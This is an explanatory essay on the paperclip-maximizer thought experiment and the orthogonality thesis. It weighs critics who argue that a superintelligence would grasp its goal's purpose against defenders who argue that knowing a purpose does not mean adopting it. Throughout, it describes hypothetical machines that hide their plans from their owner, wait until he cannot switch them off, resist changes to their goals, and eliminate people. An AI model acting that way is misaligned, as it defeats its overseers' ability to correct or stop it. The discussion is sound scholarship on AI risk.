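# Must a machine that can plan understand what its goal is for? The paperclip scenario and the orthogonality thesis

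## The paperclip machine and the objection to it

The paperclip maximizer is a thought experiment about an artificial intelligence far more capable than any human, whose only aim is to make as many paperclips as possible. It turns the Earth, and then much of the space around it, into paperclips and paperclip factories. Philosophers and AI researchers have used the story for more than twenty years to argue that a machine could be extremely clever and still pursue something people would regard as worthless. Many readers new to the story think it contradicts itself, because a machine able to take over a planet would have to understand a great deal about the planet and its people, including that paperclips hold sheets of paper together and that nobody needs a planet's worth of them. The dispute over this objection is about how knowledge, planning and motive are related in a mind.

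The standard versions of the scenario come from Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford. His *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003) defines superintelligence as an intellect that far outperforms the best human brains in practically every field, including general wisdom and social skills. Paperclips first appear in a list of ways such a machine might differ from us. Its motives need not resemble human ones, so it could have a wholly arbitrary goal, such as making paperclips, and fight every attempt to change it. Later, a well-meaning team of programmers makes a big mistake in designing the machine's goal system, and the resulting superintelligence begins to convert all of the Earth, and then more and more of space, into paperclip factories. Bostrom gave the example only a few sentences and did not explain who had wanted the paperclips or why.

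In the later version, from Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), a machine that manages a factory has the goal of making as many paperclips as possible, and it goes on to turn the Earth and then the universe beyond it into paperclips. Bostrom calls this "infrastructure profusion", meaning that a machine turns nearly everything it can reach into equipment for achieving its goal. He distinguishes it from perverse instantiation, in which a machine fulfils a goal as literally stated but in a way that the people who set it did not want. For example, a machine told to "Make us smile" paralyses people's facial muscles into permanent grins. Bostrom thinks a modest target would not prevent infrastructure profusion. *Superintelligence 12*, a summary of the book's failure modes, describes an agent whose goal is to make only ten paperclips. Once it seems to have ten, its goal always favours becoming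 slightly more certain of the count over stopping, so it keeps using resources to check.

In an August 2014 Salon interview with the journalist Andrew Leonard, *Our weird robot apocalypse*, Bostrom explained what would happen to people. Humans might switch the machine off, which would mean fewer paperclips, so the machine has a reason to get rid of humans early. Their bodies also contain atoms that it could use. Retellings often turn this into a story about a careless boss. The book reviewer at Fourmilab, for example, blames the loss of the visible universe on a factory manager who did not hire a philosopher to think the goal through.

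### Who used the example first

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Bostrom both have a claim to originating the paperclip example. The earliest known public mention is by Yudkowsky, an AI theorist and co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). On 11 March 2003 he wrote to the Extropians, a mailing list for people interested in future technology, about hostile AIs whose only admirable quality would be raw intelligence, which they would devote to making endless paperclips. He mentioned this in passing and did not present it as a new idea. Bostrom gave his paper at a conference in Baden-Baden that opened on 28 July that year, and he put it on his website within days of the event.

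Yudkowsky therefore used the example publicly more than four months before Bostrom, but people write conference papers well before they present them, so Bostrom may have had it on paper by March. He credits nobody for it, though the same paper cites Yudkowsky on other matters. Yudkowsky has been fairly cautious about his own claim. In a conversation with the podcaster Sam Harris, published as MIRI's *Sam Harris and Eliezer Yudkowsky on “AI: Racing Toward the Brink”* (2018), he answered "As far as I know, it's me" and then allowed that it could still be Bostrom. In 2023 he offered $200 for an older message that he remembers writing, but no such message seems to have surfaced. Searches of the archives have found nothing before March 2003, although at least one of them also missed a paperclip exchange from February 2004, so the lack of an older message proves little. Yudkowsky has the earliest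 surviving use and Bostrom the first published account. Nobody can say who thought of it first. The two men knew each other's work, so either could have borrowed the example, or both could have thought of it independently. They also disagree about its moral, since Yudkowsky's original machine ends up with its goal by accident, without anyone asking it for paperclips.

### Goals, sub-goals and purposes

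A few terms make the objection easier to state. Suppose two parents give their daughter a sticker for every book she finishes over the summer, and suppose, somewhat unrealistically, that she cares only about how many stickers she has. Having stickers is then her *final goal*, which she pursues for its own sake. Finishing books is a *sub-goal*, or instrumental goal, which she pursues only because it helps with a further goal. If her parents began to give stickers for washing dishes instead, she would stop reading. The *intended purpose* of the scheme is what the people who set it up wanted to gain by it, in this case a daughter who reads well and likes reading. Her *utility function* is a rule that gives each possible outcome a number, which she tries to make as large as possible. Here, that number is how many stickers she has.

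A girl whose parents reward her for each book she reads will soon notice that thin books earn as much as thick ones. She may know that her parents weren't hoping for forty picture books. Most real children care at least somewhat about what their parents want, which is why such schemes work as well as they do. The paperclip machine is like a girl with vastly more ability who doesn't care what her parents want. People who raise the objection doubt that so much ability can exist without that care.

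### The objection in four steps

The doubt is nearly as old as the example. In *Re: Ethics was In defense of physics*, a message to the SL4 mailing list, Yudkowsky (2004) replied to Keith Henson, who had suggested that a machine that began to think about what people use paperclips for might change its product. It could try plastic clips instead of metal ones, or switch to report covers because they work better. It might eventually doubt that anyone needed to fasten sheets of paper at all, and turn to magnetic storage. Ten years later, Leonard raised a broader version of the doubt in Salon. He found the doom that Bostrom described "kind of dumb", and asked why machines so much smarter than people would not be smart enough to understand what people had meant.

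In the conversation with Harris, Yudkowsky observed that this reaction comes most naturally to people with a lot of respect for intelligence. They can picture a very powerful machine but wonder why it would just make paperclips. Other people, who think of AI as lifeless and obedient, find it obvious that a machine might make paperclips forever but hard to believe that it could become powerful.

Set out as an argument, the objection runs as follows.

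1. To take over the world's resources, a machine has to form and carry out intricate sub-goals.
2. To form those sub-goals, it needs a rich understanding of people, firms and markets.
3. Whoever has that understanding knows that people make paperclips in order to sell and use them.
4. So the machine would not make paperclips without limit.

Hardly anyone disputes step 1. In *Let's make paperclips!*, the computer scientist Venkat Arun lists some of what unlimited production would require: huge amounts of steel, better ways to extract and process raw materials, missions to other planets, the energy to power them, and enough intelligence to coordinate it all. Bostrom's machine must also prevent anyone from switching it off.

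Step 2 is plausible too, at least early on. Before the machine has mines and power stations, it has to get steel and electricity from the people who own them. The economist Joshua Gans, in *AI and the paperclip problem*, calls the ideas behind the fear of losing control "profoundly economic", and argues that the catastrophe comes about only under some important assumptions. Dealing with people matters as well. Bostrom wrote in 2003 that even a superintelligence on an isolated computer with only a text interface might escape by persuading its handlers to release it. A machine could hardly do that without a good grasp of what its handlers believe and want. A machine with sufficiently advanced technology might be able to build everything for itself without bargaining, but if it fits Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, it has the social understanding anyway.

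Given that much understanding, step 3 is close to trivial, and Bostrom's own proposals rely on knowledge of this kind. In the paper that introduced the paperclip machine, he suggested that people could use a superintelligence to work out the real intention behind a request, so that clumsy wording would do less damage. This assumes that such a machine could find out what people meant. Anyone who defends the scenario by supposing that the machine knows nothing about offices and customers is defending a different scenario from Bostrom's.

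The argument has a gap between step 3 and step 4, because steps 1 to 3 concern what the machine knows and step 4 concerns what it does. It needs a further premise that links knowledge to motive, roughly that *a machine that knows what its goal is for will pursue the goal only as far as that purpose requires*. Without this premise the conclusion does not follow, since the girl in the example understands her parents very well and still goes for the picture books. Adding the premise makes the argument valid, and the question becomes whether the premise is true of every possible mind, only of minds built in certain ways, or of none.

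Henson's message shows how easy it is to assume the premise without noticing. His machine moves from metal clips to plastic ones and then to report covers because each holds papers together better than the last. That reasoning is sound if holding papers together is the machine's final goal and paperclips are a sub-goal. As Bostrom (2012) points out in *The Superintelligent Will*, an intelligent agent will routinely change its sub-goals in light of new information. But if paperclips are the final goal, the merits of report covers give the machine no reason to switch. Yudkowsky replied in this spirit, asking, "What does it matter so long as there are paperclips?"

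His reply is correct about the machine he describes, a mind that wants only paperclips. He does not show that a mind that understands so much could acquire that final goal or keep it. Henson might fairly have asked for an argument on both points.

In a September 2014 article, reprinted in Hot Air's *You should be terrified of superintelligent machines* (2014), Bostrom wrote that there is "nothing paradoxical" about an AI whose sole final goal is to maximize the number of paperclips, or to count the grains of sand on the Philippine island of Boracay. This claim rests on the orthogonality thesis, which holds that an agent's intelligence, whether low or high, puts hardly any limit in principle on what its final goal can be.

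### Three meanings of "understanding the purpose"

Some of the disagreement comes from the phrase "understanding the purpose", which people use for at least three different things.

Understanding what a goal is for can mean knowing what the machine's makers wanted, which is knowledge about particular people. The factory owner presumably wanted a profitable business, a few million paperclips a year, and living customers to buy them. A machine could learn this from the company's accounts or by asking. It could also learn which outcomes the owner never thought to rule out because no sane employee would have considered them.

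Understanding what the goal is for can also mean knowing what paperclips are for, which is knowledge about an object and how people use it. This often goes together with knowing what the makers wanted, but one can know either without the other. Somebody might open a paperclip factory to win a bet or to keep a town in work, and the paperclips would still hold paper together. In Yudkowsky's version, nobody wanted paperclips in the first place. The machine could know exactly what paperclips are for and also know that its makers had been trying to build something else.

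Finally, people use the phrase to mean judging whether the goal is worth pursuing. To judge its own goal, the machine needs a standard as well as information. Turning the Earth into paperclips is a disaster by the owner's standard but a success by one that counts only paperclips. Some philosophers think there is also a standard that any sufficiently rational being would recognise, whatever it started out wanting, and a machine that recognised it might find its goal absurd.

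People disagree about which of these intelligence brings, and about whether having it changes what the machine does. Few dispute that it brings the two kinds of factual knowledge, since a machine able to outmanoeuvre every government on Earth would know what its makers wanted and what paperclips are for. Critics of the scenario think this knowledge must shape the machine's plans, either because good planning involves a sense of what the task is for or because an instruction as bare as "make paperclips" has no definite meaning without its purpose. Defenders answer that the machine would treat the same facts as useful information about people. Knowing what its owner wanted would help it predict when he would become alarmed, and work out what to tell him until it was too late for him to act.

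The two sides disagree about whether intelligence gives a machine the ability to judge its goal, and the answer depends largely on how intelligence is defined. In 2003 Bostrom counted general wisdom among the abilities of a superintelligence, and he wrote that so far as ethics is a matter of finding correct answers by reasoning, such a machine could do it better than people can. In 2012 he used "intelligence" more narrowly, to mean roughly skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends. He allowed that a machine might have this skill to perfection and still lack some other faculty needed to fully grasp moral facts. A superintelligence that never asked whether paperclips were worth making would therefore lack part of intelligence in the broad sense, but not in the narrow one.

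Even a machine that asked what its goal was for, and answered correctly, might keep making paperclips. In the transcript that MIRI published, Yudkowsky told Harris that facts do not motivate by themselves, and that one could know everything about what is good and still make paperclips. Harris was not persuaded that facts and values are so separate, and he thinks that greater intelligence leads minds toward certain goals, including human wellbeing. But he granted that no law of nature would stop someone from building a machine that was brilliant at turning matter into useful objects and used that ability to cover the world with paperclips.

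## The case that skilled planning includes knowing what the task is for

Most critics of the paperclip scenario do not state the premise that would link what a machine knows to what it does. They start from what good planning involves and argue that a mind able to plan the takeover of a planet could not misunderstand its task so badly. An early version of this argument arose in a dispute about smiley faces.

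### Clever enough to run the galaxy

In 2001 Bill Hibbard, a researcher at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, proposed hard-wiring superintelligent machines to recognise human happiness in faces, voices and body language, and to value it. Yudkowsky criticised the idea in 2006, in a draft chapter for a book that Bostrom was editing. If engineers trained a neural network, a program that learns from examples, to tell smiling faces from frowning ones, it might classify a tiny picture of a smiley with smiling people. A superintelligence built around this network could then fill the galaxy with molecular smileys, counting each as a happy human.

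Hibbard (2006), in *Reply to AIRisk*, answered that the story rests on contradictory assumptions, because the machine is intelligent enough to control the galaxy but too unintelligent to distinguish a tiny smiley from a human face. In an email to Yudkowsky that June, he had already argued that by the time anyone can build a superintelligence, they will also be able to build a recogniser more accurate than any person, and that a critic should not assume a poor implementation of the idea he is criticising. He added that he had improved the design in 2004, so that the recogniser would keep learning and the people it recognised would confirm its judgements. Two days later, in another email to Yudkowsky, he complained that the examples "fail trivially" and reveal no general problem.

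Heylighen (2026) still makes this complaint in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, where he cites Hibbard when remarking that reducing happiness to a number of smileys is hardly a sign of intelligence.

Whether Hibbard's two assumptions conflict depends on which part of the machine can tell smileys from people. The machine could have a recogniser that gives each scene a happiness score and a planner that models the world and looks for ways to raise the score. A planner that can rearrange a galaxy certainly knows that smileys are not people. But if the recogniser gives smileys a high score, making them is still a good way to raise the score. Hibbard is right that the machine would have this knowledge, but he does not show that it would affect the score. He only trusts future engineers to make the recogniser as good as the planner.

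Yudkowsky did not share that trust. In *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, Richard Loosemore (2014) quotes his later answer that even if the engineers use a million training pictures, the simplest rule that fits them all may not exclude every smiley a superintelligence could invent. Yudkowsky added that if the rule did exclude them all, the machine would fill the galaxy with as many smiling human faces as the available matter allowed. The second point is more damaging, because better recognition does not help if the number of smiling faces was the wrong thing to maximize.

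Hibbard later gave a warning much like Yudkowsky's. Hibbard (2014), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, imagines a company called Omniscience that supplies everyone with an electronic companion. Its central AI learns a model of human society from their conversations, one too complex for any person to understand, and the chief executive tells it to maximize profits. Most people would balance such an order against norms like "do not kill" and "do not steal". The AI avoids harmful acts only where it expects legal consequences that would lower profits, and commits them where it can escape those consequences. Hibbard concludes that its explicit instructions must include social norms, and credits Yudkowsky as a leader in warning about this kind of danger. Whatever he meant in 2006, by 2014 Hibbard plainly did not think that understanding people was enough to make a machine respect their norms.

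### Weighing one goal against another

The psychologist Steven Pinker argues that choosing the action that best satisfies conflicting goals is part of what intelligence consists of, rather than an extra feature that engineers might forget to install. He says the same of working out from context what a speaker means. In a passage reproduced in ArtsJournal's *Afraid The Robots Will Take Over?*, he calls a system "artificially stupid" if it pursues one goal, such as making paperclips, while oblivious to every other, such as not turning people into paperclips. In *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas* (2019), he calls such scenarios "self-refuting" because they require a machine brilliant enough to rewire brains but foolish enough to cause havoc through elementary misunderstandings.

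Most skilled work requires knowing what the task is for. Pinker gives the example of a machine whose job is to maintain the water level behind a dam, and which floods a town to do it. A human engineer who did that would be incompetent, because the job always included keeping the town dry, whether or not anyone had said so. Much of an engineer's skill is in balancing such demands, and nobody would want a program that could attend to only one of them.

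The paperclip machine, however, balances demands all the time. It has to decide whether to open another mine or save the energy for rockets, and whether to deceive an official now or wait. Each time, it chooses the option that leads to more paperclips. It has no second final goal, and Pinker gives a reason in the same essay why intelligence would not supply one. Responding to a different fear, that clever machines will want to dominate us, he writes that goals are "extraneous to the intelligence" and that being smart is not the same as wanting something. By the same reasoning, it is hard to see why intelligence should bring a desire to spare people.

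Pinker could reply that the machine's builders would give it many goals. He says that people develop AI, like any other technology, to satisfy multiple conditions, and that they test it before using it. That may well be true, but it is a claim about the builders. His point about speakers' intentions does concern intelligence itself, but it supports only step 3 of the original objection, that the machine would know what its owner meant.

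### Understanding people well enough to fool them

Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, argues that a machine dangerous in the way Bostrom describes must understand human morality. His argument does not assume that intelligence produces goals by itself. *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence* (Davis, 2014), a review of Bostrom's book, begins with Bostrom's claim that a superintelligence would be superhumanly good at manipulating people. To be that good, a machine needs to know what people consider moral, because it will be at a great disadvantage with them if it comes across as completely amoral. Davis sees some truth in the idea, central to *The Lord of the Rings* and *Harry Potter*, that failing to understand other people's moral standards is a strategic weakness. Once a machine understands human morality, Davis finds it hard to see what technical difficulty remains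 in getting it to follow that morality.

Bostrom stressed how hard it is to define a moral term for a machine. The definition, he wrote, must ultimately be written in terms of basic machine operations and the contents of memory registers, and he compared the task with the hard problem of getting computers to see. Davis replies that computer vision is itself a central problem of AI, which Bostrom assumes researchers will solve. If a machine already has a concept of cruelty, its makers don't have to build one out of memory registers. Davis thinks that getting a machine to understand ethics as people now do is one of the easier problems in AI, and that researchers must solve it anyway if machines are to follow stories.

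Davis proposes a rule to show how the makers could use this understanding. They choose admirable people who are now dead, whose biographies the machine has read on the web, and tell it: "Don't do anything that these people would have mostly seriously disapproved of." The people have to be dead because a machine might manipulate the preferences of living ones. The machine only has to predict how most of these people would have reacted to a plan, so nobody has to define goodness, and their reaction to turning the Earth into paperclips is easy to predict. Davis points out that people acquire their moral sense partly in this way, and that the rule is easy to explain.

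Davis intends his proposal only as a minimum standard that would stop a machine from exterminating or enslaving us, not as a guide to everyday decisions or a contribution to moral philosophy. It would be useless until a machine had very powerful understanding, though he notes that the same is true of all Bostrom's solutions. Unlike Bostrom, Davis does not want the machine to look for a better morality than ours. The machine might decide, like the King of Brobdingnag in *Gulliver's Travels*, that people are vermin, and replace them with some worthier species. He would feel safer with a superintelligence guided by the morality of 2014, or even of 1700.

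Davis makes a good case that the machine would understand morality, but he does not claim that understanding would make it behave morally. People have to give the machine his rule, and he accepts that a foolish or malicious person might create a superintelligence with no moral sense. His proposal also assumes that an instruction in English can change what the machine ultimately tries to do. If its final goal were already to make as many paperclips as possible, the machine would only learn from Davis's instruction what he wanted. Language models have since made this a practical question, because they learn a great deal about human morality before anyone gives them instructions.

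### Could a machine know that its plan was a mistake?

Loosemore tries to show that the machine in these stories contradicts itself, whatever its values are. His title comes from Gary Marcus's 2012 example of a computer that is programmed to maximize human pleasure and might put us all on an intravenous dopamine drip. Luke Muehlhauser of MIRI described a similar machine that rewires people's brains so that they are happiest sitting quietly in jars. Loosemore remarks that most of us would question the sanity of a person who seriously suggested this plan, whereas Muehlhauser attributes it to a superintelligence.

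He blames the oddity on a design he calls Canonical Logical AI, which he thinks the storytellers take for granted. In this design, each symbol stands for something in the world, and logical rules combine the symbols into statements with degrees of truth. The machine's goals are also statements. A planner breaks each goal into sub-goals, and a utility function scores possible states of the world. The machine then chooses whatever has the highest expected utility, the average score of the possible outcomes weighted by their likelihood.

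According to Loosemore, the storytellers also assume a "Doctrine of Logical Infallibility". A machine that follows this doctrine may hold a conclusion with only 80% confidence, but it never considers that the reasoning behind the conclusion may have gone wrong.

A superintelligence would know that abstract concepts fit the world loosely, that its probabilities contain errors, and that limited computing power forces it to cut its searches short, sometimes at a point that affects the answer. Suppose its planner concludes that dopamine drips are the way to make people happy, and the programmers object that this plan is a perfect example of how its reasoning can conflict violently with the evidence. Loosemore writes that the story works only if the machine replies "I don't care." It would have to know that it was fallible while behaving as if it were infallible. He thinks no coherent system could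 tolerate this, and that the machine would change its own design to remove the conflict. *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, a longer version from 2015, predicts that the engineers will enlist the machine's help in redesigning it long before they give it access to any dopamine. The machine would recommend the change because it predicted its own instability, without any appeal to human values.

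Loosemore prefers a design that depends on many *weak constraints*, each of which favors some result but can't dictate it. Someone reading a smudged word, for example, uses the shapes of the letters and the rest of the sentence to find the word that fits best overall, even if one letter looks wrong. In what Loosemore calls a swarm relaxation system, huge numbers of simple elements adjust to one another in this way, and the system's motives come from the same process as its thoughts. Everything a nanny of this design knew about happy lives would count against the dopamine plan, as would the protests of the people in its care, and one strange inference could hardly outweigh all of that.

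As evidence, he points out that nobody has built a logical system with human-level general intelligence, while there are about seven billion swarm relaxation systems, by which he means people. He was largely right about which approach would get further, since today's most capable AI systems are neural networks, which he considers closer to his design than to the logical one. But the existence of seven billion people does not show that such minds adopt other people's purposes, since many people know exactly what somebody else wants and do something different.

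In *Is the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility Taken Seriously?*, an online exchange about Loosemore's paper, critics argue that he put the infallibility in the wrong place. One says the nanny could fully accept that it might be wrong about facts. It would listen to the protests, believe them, and conclude that its programmers now regarded its goal as a mistake. It would carry on because its goal is not to do what the programmers want. Another suggests that Loosemore is really describing "goal infallibility". If the machine's goal is to make human brain chemistry match a pattern taken from training data, no argument about true happiness will convince it that it has misread the goal.

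Loosemore replied that sticking to the literal goal despite massive evidence of a mismatch was exactly what he meant by the doctrine. He also reported that Steve Omohundro, one of the AI researchers he was criticizing, had accepted in conversation that the doctrine was implicit in the designs they were discussing.

Who is right depends on what the machine's goal is. If it is trying to make people happy in the ordinary sense and concludes that forcing them onto drips will do so, it has made a mistake about happiness, and a good reasoner would correct that mistake when people objected. Loosemore is right about this case, and he did not invent it, since Muehlhauser wrote of a machine "successfully designed with motivations of benevolence towards humanity" that goes wrong anyway. But if the machine's goal is to produce a pattern of brain chemistry, the plan contains no mistake. The paperclip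 machine makes no mistake either, because it correctly believes that its plan will produce more paperclips than any alternative. Learning that its owner wanted fewer does not contradict anything it believes. Rob Bensinger's reply to Loosemore centers on this distinction between a mistaken belief and an unwanted goal.

### Why would it misread only this goal?

Loosemore has another argument that does not depend on finding a contradiction. He asks why the nanny, if it can go so badly wrong about happiness, doesn't go wrong about everything else. He thinks a machine capable of the dopamine plan would more likely have "spent its entire childhood pulling the same kind of stunt", in which case it could never have become superintelligent.

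The paperclip machine is open to the same charge of selective stupidity. It has to achieve thousands of sub-goals to take over the world, and reading them literally would ruin many of them. If one sub-goal is to keep the safety inspector happy, a literal-minded machine could drug him. If another is to own a million tonnes of steel, it could buy shipwrecks on the ocean floor. A machine that worked like this would soon be bankrupt or switched off, so the paperclip machine must be able to tell what each sub-goal is for. Critics ask why this ability should fail only for the final goal, where the scenario requires it to fail. Some of them conclude that a literal-minded machine could never threaten us all. The computer scientist Alan Bundy (2016), in *Smart Machines are Not a Threat to Humanity*, argues that the threat from AI comes from machines that are too dumb, and that these endanger individuals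 but not humanity.

Defenders of the scenario can answer that the machine would correct its sub-goals by checking them against the goals they serve. When it considers drugging the inspector, it can check why it needed him happy, which was to keep the factory open and make more paperclips. Drugging him would bring in the police and reduce paperclip production, so it drops the idea. Every sub-goal serves a further goal, which the machine can use to notice when a literal reading has missed the point. The final goal serves no further goal, which is why Henson's reasoning about report covers did not apply to a machine that wants paperclips for their own sake. If this is right, the machine uses one skill, fitting means to ends, everywhere it applies, and so is not being selectively stupid.

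Loosemore called the distinction between final goals and sub-goals "pretty artificial". He suggested that engineers could make friendliness a sub-goal, or give no goal special status and let many contextual constraints restrain them all. Both proposals are for building a different machine. He admitted that with certain planning mechanisms "you absolutely would get the crazy (to us) behaviors" he had criticised, but he denied that a machine with such a planner could ever learn enough to outsmart humanity.

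Loosemore would be right if this kind of planner went wrong from the beginning, but Yudkowsky assumes that it would not. His smiley machine appears to work well during development and becomes catastrophic only after it is smarter than its programmers. The paperclip machine could develop in the same way. While it can only run an ordinary production line, it makes the most paperclips by running the line well, which is also what the owner wants. The difference between its goal and the intended purpose shows up once it can do things that the owner never thought to forbid. Still, engineers usually try a general-purpose system on many different tasks, and a badly literal one would probably fail visibly on some of them. Loosemore therefore has good reason to expect some warning signs, but less reason to think that a machine that showed them could not go on becoming more intelligent.

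### Why would it keep the goal?

The AI researcher Yorick Wilks comes closest to an argument about motive. In his Gresham College lecture *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*, Wilks (2019) pointed out that Bostrom's superintelligence can, by definition, override whatever its makers programmed into it, so if its goals stay fixed, it must have chosen to keep them. People change their final goals as circumstances change, and Wilks asked why a much cleverer being would limit itself in this way, complaining that Bostrom "does not tell us". He added that, in a world shaped by evolution, fixed goals would almost by definition doom any life-form that had them.

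Bostrom does give a reason, which he calls *goal-content integrity*. An agent has reason to keep its present final goal because changing it would make that goal less likely to be achieved. If someone offered the girl who cares only about stickers a pill that would make her care only about clean dishes, she would refuse, because she knows she would collect fewer stickers after taking it. Being able to change a goal doesn't give an agent a reason to change it, so Wilks would have to show that the machine has some other desire, perhaps for freedom or survival, that matters to it more than paperclips do.

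His point about evolution is a stronger argument against rigid behaviour than against a fixed final goal. A machine could keep making paperclips as its final goal forever and still change its methods, hardware and all its sub-goals whenever circumstances required. It would also value its own survival, since it would need to survive to make paperclips. But Bostrom's reason assumes that the machine has a definite final goal to protect. If its goals were vague or in conflict, it would have no settled standard for rejecting changes to them.

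Wilks also suggests that a superintelligence might be friendly because it revered us as its creators. Most religions have involved worship of humanity's creator, without any particular assumptions about how intelligent that creator was, and a superintelligence might feel similarly about us even if it knew we were less clever. He considers this at least as plausible as Bostrom's assumption of hostile values. This could happen, but a mind could also lack reverence for its makers. The paperclip scenario also doesn't require hostility, only a machine that wants paperclips and doesn't care about people.

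### What sensible engineers would build

Much of the critics' confidence comes from what they expect of the people who build such machines. Pinker finds it absurd that humans gifted enough to design an all-powerful AI would give it control of the universe without testing how it works. He points out that death rates from industrial, domestic and transport accidents have fallen by more than 95% from their highs in the early twentieth century, as governments and engineers learned from the statistics. Davis would leave the power grid and nuclear weapons to conventional programs whose behaviour people understand very well. He would also put a device inside every robot, out of its reach, that cuts the power or sets off a small grenade on a signal. Loosemore says that real developers routinely put sanity checks into their systems.

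A machine could check its plans against what its programmers say they intended. Yudkowsky thought this an extremely good idea, but he worried that a machine with the goal of maximizing its programmers' satisfaction might rewire their brains. Loosemore asks why a machine that is supposed to consult its programmers before acting would rewire them first. The two men seem to have different designs in mind. Rewiring the programmers without asking would break a rule that every plan requires consulting them, but it could be an excellent way to maximize their satisfaction if that were the machine's goal. A sensible engineer would choose the design with the rule, and would then have to write the rule carefully enough that a far cleverer machine could not get around it.

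The safety record is less reassuring than it looks, because people learn from accidents only if they survive them, and they might not get a second chance after a machine took over the world. Intelligent builders could also cause a disaster. In Hibbard's story, the chief executive of Omniscience tells the machine to maximize profits because he cannot understand its model of society well enough to guide it in detail. Pinker claims that the paperclip scenario is self-refuting, but good engineering could make such a catastrophe very unlikely without making the scenario self-refuting. Bostrom's 2003 version begins with a well-meaning team making a big mistake, as such teams sometimes do.

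## The case that knowing a purpose does not mean adopting it

To show that the paperclip scenario is consistent, its defenders need only describe one possible machine that knows what paperclips are for and still makes them without limit. Bostrom and several others make the broader claim that a machine of almost any intelligence could have almost any final goal, and they treat paperclips as just a vivid example.

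### The orthogonality thesis

*The Superintelligent Will* first argues that minds could differ from one another far more than human minds do. Hannah Arendt, a political philosopher, and Benny Hill, a bawdy television comedian, seem to have had very different minds, but their brains were nearly identical compared with the full range of possible minds. People have only ever dealt with minds from a small part of that range, so they tend to expect human motives everywhere. Bostrom borrows an example from Yudkowsky about old science fiction magazines, whose covers showed a bug-eyed monster carrying off a woman in a torn dress. The covers wrongly assumed that such a creature would find a human woman attractive. One might guess that an alien cared about food, injury or its young, because it would have evolved, but an artificial mind need not care about any of these.

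Bostrom then pictures intelligence and final goals as the two axes of a graph, at right angles to each other (hence "orthogonal"), where each point represents a possible agent. He admits some exceptions. A very simple machine may not have enough memory for a complicated goal. A goal also has to be connected to a machine's decisions to count as the machine's goal, which takes processing power and perhaps some intelligence. And an intelligent machine that urgently wants to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

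Bostrom's Oxford colleague Stuart Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, concedes that the thesis is false if taken literally. It is hard to see how an agent that wanted to be much less efficient could have become intelligent. An agent also could not function if describing its goal took five planets' worth of material, or if checking the goal took twenty years each time. Armstrong therefore defends a restricted version, in which highly intelligent agents can have more or less any final goal that is simple enough to use and does not refer to their own intelligence. The goal of making paperclips meets both conditions.

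This argument depends on using "intelligence" in a narrow sense, to mean skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends. Bostrom avoids the word "rationality" because some philosophers use it to mean more than this. He borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who imagined a man who cares about his future pains and pleasures in the normal way, except for those that will come on a Tuesday. To avoid a mild headache on Wednesday, he would happily book an agonising operation for Tuesday. Parfit thought this preference irrational. Bostrom takes no position on that, because the man could still be excellent at finding a surgeon and getting the appointment he wants.

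### Belief and desire

The thesis has a precursor in the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume's view that beliefs cannot move anyone to act without some desire. Hume saw nothing unreasonable in preferring "the destruction of the whole world to the scratching of my finger." If he was right, a machine could learn everything about offices, customers and loose sheets of paper without acquiring any motive to serve them. The original objection depends on the unstated premise that a machine which knows what its goal is for will pursue it only as far as that purpose requires, and this premise would then be false.

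Philosophers still argue about Hume's view, and Bostrom does not want to depend on it. Even if some beliefs motivate by themselves, so that anyone who truly believes an act is wrong feels some pull against it, a machine could feel that pull and still have a standing desire for paperclips strong enough to override it. A gambler may likewise feel that he should stop and place another bet anyway. High intelligence also may not bring the motivating beliefs with it. A machine might predict very accurately what people will call wrong without believing that anything is wrong. Engineers might also build a powerful system so alien that it has nothing like beliefs or desires, in which case theories about how human beliefs motivate would not apply to it.

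Bostrom offers these only as possibilities, but they do show how much an opponent has to establish. The opponent must show that some beliefs motivate, that every sufficiently intelligent machine would acquire those beliefs, and that no other desire could outweigh them. Some philosophers do argue for something like this about moral beliefs, but it would be odd to argue for it about beliefs concerning paperclips.

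### A machine that knows and does not care

The most direct defence of the scenario is to describe how the machine would work. Suppose it has a world model, which takes a plan π together with everything the machine knows, K, and gives a probability for each number of paperclips that might result. Another part of the machine compares the plans and carries out the one with the largest expected number:

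$$\pi^{*} = \arg\max_{\pi} \sum_{n} n \cdot P(N = n \mid \pi, K)$$

The machine multiplies each possible number of paperclips by its probability under a given plan, adds up the results, and picks the plan with the highest total.

The machine's knowledge, K, can include anything a person could know, such as what the factory owner had in mind, what his customers do with paperclips, and how he would feel if he saw the machine's plans. All of this affects the probabilities the machine assigns to outcomes, but the machine still multiplies each probability only by the number of paperclips in that outcome.

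Suppose a machine built to make paperclips can either expand production at once or quietly fill its owner's orders and expand when he can no longer stop it. With invented numbers, expanding at once will yield 1,000 million paperclips if the owner lets it continue and 10 million if he switches it off, while waiting will yield 800 million. At first the machine knows little about him and puts the chance that he will switch it off at 10%. Expanding at once would then produce an average of 0.9 × 1,000 + 0.1 × 10 = 901 million paperclips, so it prepares to do that. Then it learns that he wanted five million a year for offices and would be horrified by more. It raises its estimate to 95%, and the average falls to 0.05 × 1,000 + 0.95 × 10 = 59.5 million, so it fills his orders and waits.

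Learning what the paperclips were for completely changed the machine's behaviour, and for a while it appeared to serve its owner well, but its standard for comparing plans stayed the same. To build a machine that did serve the owner, an engineer could keep the same world model and replace the number of paperclips with a measure of how well each outcome fitted the owner's wishes. Armstrong points out that the orthogonality thesis is trivially true for such a design, because anyone can swap one utility function for another.

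According to Yudkowsky, in *Orthogonality Thesis*, a paperclip-maximizing machine only has to answer questions of fact, namely how many paperclips a policy would produce and which policy would produce a lot of them. It never considers value, so taking a person apart for the atoms does not mean it has concluded that people have little value. For the same reason, its existence would not show that all moralities are equally well founded. *You can't get more paperclips that way*, an article on the explanatory website Arbital, which carried much of this debate, suggests imagining a time machine instead of a mind. The time machine emits whatever signals lead to the most paperclips, and nobody would expect to change its output by explaining what offices need.

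Heylighen objects that classical decision theory assumes from the outset that knowledge and values are separate, because it represents them with independent variables. He is right, and the formula above does the same. But a defender who wants to show that such a design is possible may specify it that way. The more serious problem is that nobody could run the formula, because it compares every plan. A real machine has to decide which few plans to consider and which subjects to study, and those choices might depend on what it values.

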